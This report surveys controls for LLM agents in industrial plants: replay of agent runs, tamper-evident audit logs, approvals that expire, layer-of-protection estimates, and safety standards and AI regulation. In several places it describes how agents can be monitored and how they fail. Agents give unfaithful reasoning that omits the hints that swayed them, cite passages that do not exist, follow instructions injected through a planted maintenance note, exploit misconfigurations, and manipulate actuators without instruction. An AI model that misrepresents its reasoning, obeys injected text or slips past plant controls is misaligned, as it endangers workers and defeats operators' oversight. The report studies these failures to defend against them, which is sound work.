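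Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect of hidden inputs on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. They reran the code the agents had written, without calling a model. When they restored the documented settings, only 42 runs matched the originals. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the 26 additional runs had differed only in printed output. When Liu and Lu compared just the database changes and test results, resetting the generator added only four matches.

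Rerunning the model is less predictable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that models hosted by a supplier can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Rounding errors vary with how the supplier's computers group requests from different customers. The supplier may also have changed the model, so *NovaFabric* (2026) treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* got identical answers from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices. But *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee identical answers even on local software, so a plant would have to test its own installation.

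| | Replaying the checks | Rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|
| What to save | Request, plant readings and their times, rule set, versions of the checking software and simulation, votes and human decisions | Model version, full prompt, retrieved documents, tool definitions and responses, settings actually sent, seed, plant state |
| Expected result | The same verdict | Possibly a different proposal |
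| Meaning of a mismatch | A fault in the software or the record | Possibly normal variation |

The rerun must use a simulated plant, never the live one. Saved tool responses may not be enough, because the agent might request a reading it didn't request the first time. A single rerun also can't show how often an error occurs. If the agent proposes the same dangerous setpoint in 45 of 50 reruns, it has a consistent fault, whereas one in 50 suggests a rare error that the gate must be able to catch.

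### Agentic Redux: proofs about a log

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that the Agentic Redux design records every decision its gate makes. Each agent sees only part of the system's state and can only propose changes. The gate is a "meta-agent", which can be ordinary code despite its name. It sees the whole state and is the only component that can change it. It works out the state a proposal would produce, checks it against a list of invariants (rules that must always hold), and then approves the proposal, rejects it or escalates it to a person.

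This prevents agents that share an allowance from exceeding it together. In Sterling's example, two agents ask to spend $45,000 and $60,000 from a $100,000 budget. The meta-agent handles one proposal at a time, so it approves whichever comes first and stops the other.

The first main theorem is that if the initial state satisfies every invariant, so does every later state, whatever the agents propose. The proof is by induction. A rejected or escalated proposal leaves the state unchanged, and the meta-agent approves a new state only after that state passes every check. The theorem therefore holds even if agents hallucinate, are subject to prompt injection or are malicious.

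The second theorem is that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds entries, and the system never modifies an old one. Each entry contains the action, the time and the verdict. For a rejection or escalation, it also contains the first rule that failed and the reason.

These guarantees hold only if the invariants express the real policy, the recorded state is accurate, and the running software matches the mathematical model. A person who resolves an escalated case can approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the first guarantee also requires every human decision to preserve the invariants. The proofs also assume that all activity stops while the person decides, which is possible for a billing system but not for a reactor that keeps heating.

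Sterling provides working code for two domains, neither of which involves controlling physical equipment. In the first, the code decides whether Arizona's public health programme will pay for a drug test. The number of tests the programme covers depends on how long the patient has been abstinent, so a billing agent that has no record of a relapse may wrongly conclude that a test is covered. In the second, the code manages the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, for example by delaying publication until a fix is available or a deadline has passed.

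The formal log entry doesn't include the state that the meta-agent saw. Within Sterling's model, an auditor can recover it by replaying the approved actions in order from the initial state, because only those actions change the state. This wouldn't work in a plant, where conditions also change without an approved action, as when a tank cools. A plant using this design would have to save the readings behind each decision. It would also still need a hash chain, because the theorem covers only what the software does to the log, and an administrator might alter the file directly.

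### A model's stated reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, but this text may not give the actual reasons for the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the important causes of a decision and correctly describes how they relate. By this standard, an agent that raised the setpoint because of a production manager's note, but mentioned only the low temperature, gave an unfaithful explanation even if the temperature was low.

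Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates depended more on training method and model family than on size, so a plant can't assume that a larger model gives more faithful explanations.

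A log that keeps only the model's final answer would lose many acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts Young studied but only 28.6% of the final answers. However, some suppliers' contracts may prohibit customers from logging the reasoning, which is one reason Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records.

Citing evidence doesn't make an explanation faithful either. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of clinical trials and quoted the passages that supported their predictions. When the researchers deleted the passages one model had cited, its prediction of whether a trial would be completed stayed exactly the same in 37% of cases. Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations did not appear in the source document.

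A model's written reasoning can be more informative when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The reasoning behind a complex fault diagnosis may therefore be better evidence of how the agent reached its decision than the reasoning behind a simple setpoint change.

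An experiment can give stronger evidence of a cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited prompts and reran models to see whether the models behaved differently. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. An investigation typically cost $1–2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI investigator predict the results of such edits.

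After an incident, a plant could test whether a manager's note led an agent to request more heat by removing the note from the saved prompt and rerunning the agent 30 times in simulation. If the agent stops requesting more heat, the note probably influenced it. This test requires the full prompt and access to the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

Software can help an investigator decide which inputs to test. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,396 audit questions, such as where a value in an action came from. Its method ranks earlier messages and documents by how likely each is to be the source. It scored up to 40.9% higher than other open-weight methods on a standard ranking measure. The ranking is an inference, so the investigator still has to confirm it.

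An agent's stated reasoning is most useful to investigators as a lead. They should take it seriously if the agent wrote that it planned to get around a limit, but the absence of such a statement proves very little.

### Storage, clocks and confidentiality

The log takes little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' entries are 512 bytes each, so a plant with 40 requests an hour and five entries per request would produce about 0.9 GB a year. Saving every prompt in full would take about 79 GB a year if each request also involved five model calls, each with 45,000 characters of plant knowledge. Storing each document once and recording its hash in the log would save most of that space.

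Searching can become slow before storage runs out. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, two kinds of search took 0.16 and 0.68 seconds in a log of 50,000 lines. If search time grew in proportion to the log's size, the same searches would take about 6 and 24 seconds after a year at this plant. An indexed database would avoid most of the delay.

The gate, the controller and the historian each record times from their own clocks, which may disagree. If the gate's clock is two seconds ahead of the controller's, the log may show the steam valve opening before the gate sent the command. The plant should synchronise all the clocks to one source and regularly record how far each has drifted. A one-second error hardly matters for a large tank, but it could reverse the apparent order of events in an electrical fault. Entry numbers show only the order in which the recorder received events,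 which may differ from the order in which they happened.

A detailed log may also contain recipes, employees' names and descriptions of the plant's weaknesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This protection fails if a court or an attacker obtains the key for a whole batch.

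*aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old data and keeps the hashes, so the chain remains verifiable. But nobody can replay a decision after its inputs are gone. A plant should therefore keep the full record for at least as long as a slow failure might take to appear, or longer if the law requires it.

### Who performs the audit

An audit needs someone who had no part in the decision, such as a separate internal team, an insurer or a regulator. The plant's engineers will use the log most often, but they may have written the rules or approved the changes under review. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that can't be overwritten. If the operator and the agent's supplier might blame each other for an accident, they should agree in advance either to have a third party hold the hashes or to publish them on a blockchain.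 The operator also has to keep copies of the records, because a lost entry can't be recovered from its hash.

The auditor also needs to understand the process. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou distinguish a complete record, which contains everything needed to reconstruct the decision, from a sufficient one, which shows that the decision was justified at the time. Software can confirm that a record contains two thermometer readings, but an auditor must know the wiring to see that both came through the same faulty converter.

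Auditors must also be able to find the relevant entries. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the check that had evaluated a destructive command and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching a structured log by field returned only the relevant entry. Because the researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, a plant should run its own test by asking an outsider to reconstruct a randomly chosen change from the records alone.

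## How the six controls interact on one plant change

A dangerous change can get through even when every control works as designed, because the checks happen at different times or share a weakness. The following example, with invented numbers, shows both problems. An agent asks to raise a reactor's feed rate by 4%.

### A request for 4% more feed

The reactor runs at 80 °C with a feed of 10.0 m³ per hour, and the reaction gives off 1,000 kW of heat. The heat rises in proportion to the feed. A water jacket can remove 20 kW for every degree the water is cooler than the reactor, so it can remove 1,200 kW with water at 20 °C. A plant rule requires at least 80 kW of spare cooling after any change. The agent requests a feed of 10.4 m³ per hour, which would raise the heat to 1,040 kW.

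| Control | Input | Check | Output | Time since the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Signed readings and the agent's permission | Sensors calibrated, readings under 30 seconds old, permission covers this setpoint | Evidence accepted | 2 seconds |
| Constraints | The request and the readings | Spare cooling would be 1,200 − 1,040 = 160 kW | Pass, but a person must approve | 3 seconds |
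| Consensus | The request, the readings and a simulation | Three AI reviewers vote separately | All approve | 10 seconds |
| Human review | The request, the evidence and the votes | The engineer deals with another alarm, then studies the trends and phones a technician at the reactor | Approved | 12 minutes 10 seconds |
| Bounded actuation | The approved value | Between 8 and 11 m³ per hour, and a step of no more than 5% | Gate writes 10.4 and reads it back | 12 minutes 12 seconds |
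| Auditability | Entries from every stage | No entry missing or altered | Complete record | 12 minutes 13 seconds |

Two minutes after the readings, a cooling tower fan tripped and the water began to warm by 0.5 °C per minute. By the time the gate wrote the new feed rate, the water was at 25 °C and the jacket could remove only 1,100 kW. The log accurately shows that the change passed every check, but it left 60 kW of spare cooling, less than the 80 kW the rule requires.

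Plants had this problem long before AI agents. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a paper on estimating accident risk, describes a welding permit issued when no flammable material was present. Conditions then changed, and flammable material reached the sparks.

### Approvals that expire

When the agent made its request, the plant would have had 80 kW more spare cooling than the rule required. The water would have to warm by 4 °C to use that up. If it can't warm faster than 0.5 °C per minute, the approval is safe to use for:

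4 °C ÷ 0.5 °C per minute = 8 minutes

The eight minutes start when the sensors take the readings, not when the engineer clicks "approve". With this limit, the gate would have rejected the approval at 12 minutes and sent the request back with new readings.

The gate should also repeat its own checks on fresh readings immediately before it writes. In this case it would have rejected the change because only 60 kW of spare cooling remained. The second check protects against unexpectedly fast drift. The time limit is still needed for changes the gate can't measure, such as the technician walking away from the reactor. The gate also needs to block other changes between the second check and the write.

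*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes similar rules for software, firmware and circuit boards. An approval covers one exact version of the item, under one exact version of the rules, for a limited time. Each piece of evidence lists what would invalidate it. An approval for the reactor could list the fan's status, so that a fan trip would cancel the approval at once. Koch offers a design and reference code but no evidence from production use. The remedy in *Mind the Gap* (2025) is weaker because it still relies on the agent to obey an instruction. A language model rewrites the user's request to tell the agent to confirm the current state just before acting.

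*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals become outdated in five simulated computing systems, including a network of connected devices and a job scheduler. Of the approvals that were correct when issued, 3.4% to 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later. Faster approval wouldn't always have helped, because in two of the systems the correct verdict had changed for nearly half of all proposals after one step.

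Their remedy sets a time limit for each approval by dividing the distance to the safety threshold by the recent rate of change. This reduced the stale share to between 0 and 1.8%. In the device network, the only system where they compared the effect on performance, these limits matched the average score with no time limit (−960), whereas one fixed limit for all approvals lowered it to −1,200.

However, their formula could have failed on the reactor. If the water had been drifting by only 0.05 °C per minute before the fan tripped, the formula would have given a time limit of 80 minutes, and the gate would have accepted the approval at 12 minutes. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can outpace the estimate, and cap the time limit for any approval. A plant should use the fastest drift that a credible equipment failure could cause.

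### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers in the chemical industry often estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* describes LOPA as using estimates of how often a cause occurs, how likely each independent safeguard is to fail and how severe the consequences would be. The frequency of an accident is the frequency of the cause multiplied by each safeguard's probability of failure.

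Suppose the agent makes one dangerous feed request a year that no written rule covers. An AI reviewer and the engineer each miss 10% of such requests, and the safety instrumented system fails 1% of the time. The 10% is optimistic for the engineer, given how often people missed problems in the experiments on human review.

| Assumption | Accidents per year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards are independent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
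| The AI reviewer fails whenever the proposing model fails | 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| The engineer also approves whatever the AI reviewer approves | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 100 years |

In the second row, the AI reviewer gets no credit because it never stops the proposing model's dangerous requests. The reviewer may still score 90% on a general test, since that test would include mistakes the proposing model doesn't make.

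Bridges and colleagues say that analysts can't use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) if the safeguards aren't independent, and need a more detailed method such as fault tree analysis. Analysts also can't count the same work group twice in one scenario. If the shift engineer approves the feed increase and the same shift responds to the high-temperature alarm, only one of these counts as a safeguard. HSE (2016), the UK's workplace safety regulator, warns that it is difficult to show that an operator is independent of the other safeguards. For example, the operator may rely on the same sensor as the ordinary control system.

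Most pairs of AI checkers are only partly independent. Yang converts their measured overlap into an equivalent number of independent layers. Any two AI judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while a set of fixed rules plus one judge was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. If each checker misses 10% of dangerous actions, adding a second AI judge would only about halve the risk, while adding the rules would cut it roughly tenfold. Yang's data don't prove that the rules and judges are independent, and the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for.

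Yang also shows how a plant could easily count a safeguard twice. One judge often referred dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, but 9.8% if they don't. If its referrals go to the shift engineer, who is already counted as a safeguard in the LOPA, the plant should use the 9.8% figure.

Even a careful LOPA result is rough. Bridges and colleagues say that the inputs are typically uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and that results below one accident in 10,000 years are "meaningless" because shared human errors in operations and maintenance probably outweigh everything else. For comparison, they cite nuclear licensing calculations that predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, and count five publicly reported meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or one in 1,800. The best figure in the table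 is therefore at the limit of what the method can support. LOPA is more useful for comparing designs, such as whether a second AI reviewer or a separate temperature switch would reduce the risk more.

The accident rate depends as much on how often the agent makes dangerous requests as on the safeguards. If the agent made ten such requests a year instead of one, every accident rate in the table would be ten times higher.

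### How the controls help each other

Provenance makes human review possible, because an engineer who sees the source and time of each reading can judge whether the evidence is still good. The audit log helps engineers set time limits, since it shows how fast the water has warmed and how long approvals usually take. If approvals typically take 12 minutes, an 8-minute limit will block most requests. The plant then has to speed up review or allow only changes that leave a larger margin.

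Limits on the size of a change give people time to correct a mistake. After the 4% increase, the reactor still had 60 kW of spare cooling. The water would have had to warm by another 3 °C before the reaction produced more heat than the jacket could remove, so the operators had six minutes to cut the feed. A 20% increase would have left the cooling 100 kW short immediately.

### How the controls conflict

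Now suppose the feed is still at 10.0 m³ per hour when the fan trips, and the agent asks to lower it to 9.0. Twenty minutes after the trip, the water will reach 30 °C, and the reaction will then produce more heat than the jacket can remove. If the agent needs five minutes to notice the problem and approval takes 12, only three minutes remain, which a disagreement among the AI reviewers could use up.

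Engineers can avoid this delay by approving certain emergency actions in advance, such as a feed cut within set limits whenever the measured spare cooling falls below 80 kW. A plant measurement should trigger this permission, not an agent's claim of urgency, because an injected instruction could cause the agent to make that claim. Misra and colleagues follow this principle in ADMITBench, where an agent's authority can shrink during an incident but can't grow just because the model says it needs more. The plant's profile also fixes how far ahead to check for harm and what counts as an unsafe delay, so an agent can't pass by considering only the next few minutes.

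Auditability conflicts with confidentiality. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial faults with agents, warns that industrial data may be proprietary or sensitive and needs access controls. Such controls can also keep outsiders from learning how well a system works. The two power plants that use Fu and Gabriel's assistant don't let it send usage data to a central service, so the engineers couldn't report whether it made operators faster or the plants more reliable. Consensus makes the conflict worse because every outside company that supplies a reviewer may see the plant's recipes and weaknesses. Running all the reviewers on the plant's own computers avoids this but limits the choice of models, which may make the reviewers more alike.

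Refusing a request can also be dangerous. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) recommends that an AI system abstain or escalate to a person when it can't establish that its output is valid. This is good advice for the feed increase, because the only loss from waiting is production. But waiting is dangerous during the cooling failure, because the feed has to come down even if the agent is unsure why the water is warming.

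### Choosing a fallback

To choose a fallback, engineers work out what will happen if nothing changes and how long the plant can wait. They then subtract the time the fallback needs to take effect. If the plant can wait 20 minutes after the fan trip and the reactor needs three minutes to respond to a feed cut, the cut must begin within 17 minutes of the trip. Starting the cut when the water reaches 26 °C, 12 minutes after the trip, leaves five minutes to spare.

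| Situation | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a feed increase expires | Keep the feed at 10.0 m³ per hour | Waiting is safe while there is enough cooling |
| Nobody has answered the request for a feed cut when the water reaches 26 °C | The PLC lowers the feed to 9.0 m³ per hour | Waiting uses up the remaining cooling |
| The agent loses its connection halfway through a sequence | The PLC moves the plant to a holding point that engineers have tested | The halfway state may be unsafe |
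| The reactor reaches its shutdown temperature | The safety instrumented system stops the feed | This works without the agent or the gate |

The feed cut is only a temporary measure. At 9.0 m³ per hour, the reaction produces 900 kW, which the jacket can remove until the water reaches 35 °C, 30 minutes after the trip. By then someone must have restored the cooling or stopped the feed.

A full shutdown shouldn't be the fallback for every disagreement because, as Bridges and colleagues point out, accidents can happen when the process restarts.

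### Does safety require three layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard can be enough, because different safety questions become answerable at different times. They propose three layers, which they illustrate with a care-home robot. For the reactor, the layers would be:

| Layer | Question | When the answer becomes available |
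|---|---|---|
| User | Is the agent allowed to raise the feed, and does anyone with authority want this? | Before anyone looks at the plant's state |
| Operational | Is the plant in a condition for which engineers have approved this kind of change? | After the readings, before the write |
| Functional | Is the temperature staying within its limits as the feed rises? | During the change |

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system guarantees something if its inputs meet certain conditions. Here each layer's guarantee supplies the condition the next layer needs. For example, the functional layer guarantees temperature control only if the operational layer has confirmed that the cooling works.

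The argument has three premises. First, permission must be settled before execution, using only information available before any observation of the world. Second, whether conditions are suitable depends on sensor data that doesn't exist until execution. Third, whether the change stays safe depends on what happens while it is under way. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either violate a premise or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages inside one component.

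That last clause weakens the conclusion considerably. A single program that checks permission, then the readings, then the temperature during the change counts as three hidden layers. The argument therefore supports checks at different times, but not three separate components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that nobody can certify hidden stages independently. This is a good reason to separate them, but a single program could also log each result for an auditor to test.

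The premise about permission doesn't fit a plant well. The gate can read a thermometer without changing anything, so it can check permission and the plant's condition together, after it reads the instruments and before it allows the write. It often has to check them together, because an agent's permission may depend on the operating mode or on whether the relief valve works. The boundary between the user and operational layers is therefore optional.

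The case for checks during the change is stronger, because the water can keep warming after the gate has acted. Bensalem and colleagues consider worst-case limits set in advance too conservative to replace these checks. That may be true for a robot in a busy corridor, but engineers might be able to show that a 1% feed change is safe under every credible cooling failure.

Their probability calculation differs from LOPA. In LOPA, the safeguards back each other up, so an accident happens only if all of them fail. Here each layer guards against a different danger, so the system is safe only if all three guarantees hold:

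P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* given *U*) × P(*F* given *O* and *U*)

*U*, *O* and *F* stand for the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.857. A strong layer can't make up for a weak one. If the layers hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the system is safe at least 77% of the time, however their failures overlap. If the operational layer drops to 75%, this minimum falls to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% only increases it to 73%.

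Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together to this minimum, and Bensalem and colleagues present the result as a safe lower limit. In their own example it gives 0.830, above the exact value they calculate, 0.826. The formula treats cases where all three layers fail together as safe. Those cases matter most when one language model runs all three layers, because a single fault could then disable every check.

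## What safety standards, laws and official guidance require

The accident estimates for the reactor assumed that its safety instrumented system fails 1% of the time. Plants usually justify such figures under international safety standards that are much older than LLM agents. Newer laws and official documents address AI directly, but few clearly cover an agent that changes setpoints.

### What binds and what only advises

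Laws such as the EU AI Act are binding. Standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary until a law, permit or contract requires them, but regulators often use them to judge whether a plant is safe. In the US, the workplace safety regulator OSHA has a binding process safety rule for plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals. The rule requires employers to follow accepted good engineering practice, and OSHA has recognised the American version of IEC 61511 as an example. An employer that departs from that standard therefore needs a good justification. The recent official guidance on AI in plants is only advice.

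### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both deal with one safety function at a time, such as shutting off the steam when a tank reaches 95 °C. The more a plant relies on a function, the higher the safety integrity level (SIL) that function needs.

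| Level | Permitted failures if the function is needed at most once a year | Permitted dangerous failures if it is needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
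| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

Suppose the tank would overheat dangerously once every ten years without the shutdown, and the company will tolerate one accident in 5,000 years. The shutdown can fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires SIL 2. If a new agent raises the overheating rate to once a year, the shutdown can fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. Connecting an agent can therefore make an existing safety system inadequate even if nobody changes that system.

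IEC 61511 also limits how much a plant can rely on its ordinary control system, which would normally include the agent and its gate. Unless engineers build that system to the standard, they can't assume that it causes a dangerous situation less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). A protective function inside it can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and adding AI reviewers to the gate wouldn't let the plant claim more.

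The standard requires enough separation that a fault in the ordinary control system can't compromise the safety system. Operator screens must not allow changes to the safety program, so an agent that works through those screens shouldn't be able to change it either. Before anyone modifies the safety system, the plant has to analyse the effect on safety and authorise the change. IEC 61508 also calls for an assessment by someone independent of the work, and at SIL 4 the assessor should be a separate organisation.

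### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Hardware often fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from operating data. A software fault is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore requires evidence of how engineers specified, designed, reviewed and tested the software. They should be able to trace each safety requirement through the design to the code and the tests. Engineers can't trace requirements this way in an LLM, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training and they can't identify which ones implement "shut off the steam at 95 °C".

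Testing is a weak substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the minimum for SIL 3, testers would need about 3,000 realistic demands in a row without a failure. They would have to start again whenever the supplier updated the model or an engineer changed the prompt. The tests might also omit the unusual alarm or planted maintenance note that later causes a failure in operation.

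The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists the use of AI to correct faults among the techniques it does not recommend at SIL 2 and above. A developer can still use such a technique if they justify it to the assessor, but it is much easier to keep the LLM out of the safety function and qualify a conventional shutdown.

*Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC numbered TR 5469, offers a way to think about less clear cases. It contains no requirements. It puts AI technologies into three classes:

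- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology using existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods can supply it.

The document separately considers how close the AI is to a safety function. An LLM that decides when to shut off the steam would be part of the function, and probably in Class III. An LLM that only proposes setpoints is outside the function but can still make dangerous situations more frequent. An LLM with no path to the controllers comes closest to having no effect. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this approach into requirements.

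### Zones and access rules in ISA/IEC 62443

ISA/IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for protecting industrial control systems from attack. Engineers divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and connect them only through controlled channels called conduits. The safety system, the PLC, the operator screens and the agent's server could each have a zone, with the execution gate on the only conduit from the agent to the controls. If engineers can't separate safety equipment from the rest, they must treat the whole zone as safety-related. An agent's server in that zone would then need the same protection as the safety system.

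Each zone has a target security level, from 1 for protection against accidental misuse to 4 for protection against highly capable and well-funded attackers. The access rules apply to software as well as people, so an agent needs its own credentials and limited permissions. Only level 4 requires a system to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process and to be able to store its audit records on media that can't be overwritten.

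These standards are designed to keep out intruders and limit what authorised users can reach. An agent with valid credentials can still request a bad setpoint without breaking the access rules.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with seven partner agencies, gives the most direct official advice on LLMs in plants. It advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent data. The document uses "safety" to mean functional safety, so a narrow reading would cover only functions such as an emergency shutdown. A plant would be wise to read it more broadly, because a routine increase in a reactor's feed can also endanger people.

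CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing change procedure. If it updates control logic, the plant should add points where a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change of state brings in a person.

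The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI persistent access back into it. This suits an agent that analyses data and writes work orders, but an agent that changes setpoints needs access to the network. A plant that grants this access departs from the preferred design and should have to justify the exception.

Logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. The plant should set performance thresholds below which it returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and its safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and expect vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Before adopting AI, the owner should check whether an established technology would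 meet the need.

### The US guidance of 2026

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with other US agencies and published on 29 April 2026, covers plant security in general. Under zero trust, a system checks every access request, even from users and devices already inside the network. Several of the recommended measures would suit an agent, including separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC and privileged access that expires when the work is done.

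Some of the advice would also prevent security controls from becoming a hazard. Operators need emergency access so that a failed control can't lock them out of their equipment. CISA considers digital signatures generally safer than full encryption in OT, because signed messages remain readable and an expired certificate need not stop them.

CISA recommends a formal management-of-change process for every change, typically with engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, a check of the equipment's physical limits, and management approval. The plant should make a full backup before and after each configuration change. An agent couldn't adjust a setpoint every ten minutes if each adjustment had to go through this process. A workable approach is to put the agent's permitted ranges, rules and model version through the full process, then treat changes within those ranges like an operator's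 routine adjustments.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that misbehave. In the document, "super intelligence" means AI, and "SI agents" are systems that act autonomously towards a goal. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

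The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One example is an agent manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways. Opening a forbidden valve could therefore count even if it affected nobody outside the plant. However, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A plant that adopts the definition will need another procedure for the planted maintenance note, such as its ordinary response to cyberattacks.

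NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. In a plant, an old engineering computer with an unused write path is therefore a risk even if no outsider knows about it. The agencies also recommend sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, building a quick way to terminate their activity, and setting criteria for near misses in advance. A plant would have to decide, for example, whether an agent's request for a forbidden setpoint is a near miss or a routine refusal.

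### When the EU AI Act treats industrial AI as high-risk

The EU AI Act reserves its most demanding duties for high-risk systems. In industry, these include AI safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and in some products that need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as certain pressure equipment. Chemical plants and steelworks are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so an agent there may fall outside the high-risk rules even if its mistakes could kill someone.

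Whether an agent is high-risk depends partly on what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains in its introductory text that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation don't have one. A supplier could therefore argue that an agent sold to save steam is not high-risk, even though it can overheat the same tank as an agent sold to prevent accidents.

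That argument may not always succeed. The original 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers people or property, which could include an agent with write access to a reactor. Introductory text helps courts interpret a law but doesn't replace its definitions, so a supplier should check the amended definition before relying on the exclusion.

For high-risk systems, three articles of the Act matter most here:

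| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open for a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether the log can resist tampering, and whether it includes later process readings |
| 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state | How many errors a reviewer must catch, and how many requests one person may handle |
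| 26 | The organisation using the system must assign competent people with enough authority, monitor its operation and keep logs for at least six months | Whether six months is long enough to investigate a slow failure |

Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments on human review suggest that awareness alone won't prevent it. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

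These duties were due to start in August 2026. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by a German workplace safety commission, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) includes critical infrastructure in the first group. An agent that protects a power station could therefore operate until December 2027 before the high-risk duties apply to it.

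### Machinery and self-evolving safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. The regulation covers machinery such as robots, presses and packaging lines, but generally not a heated tank with no moving parts.

The regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers a collision detector that keeps learning after installation, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that learned only during development.

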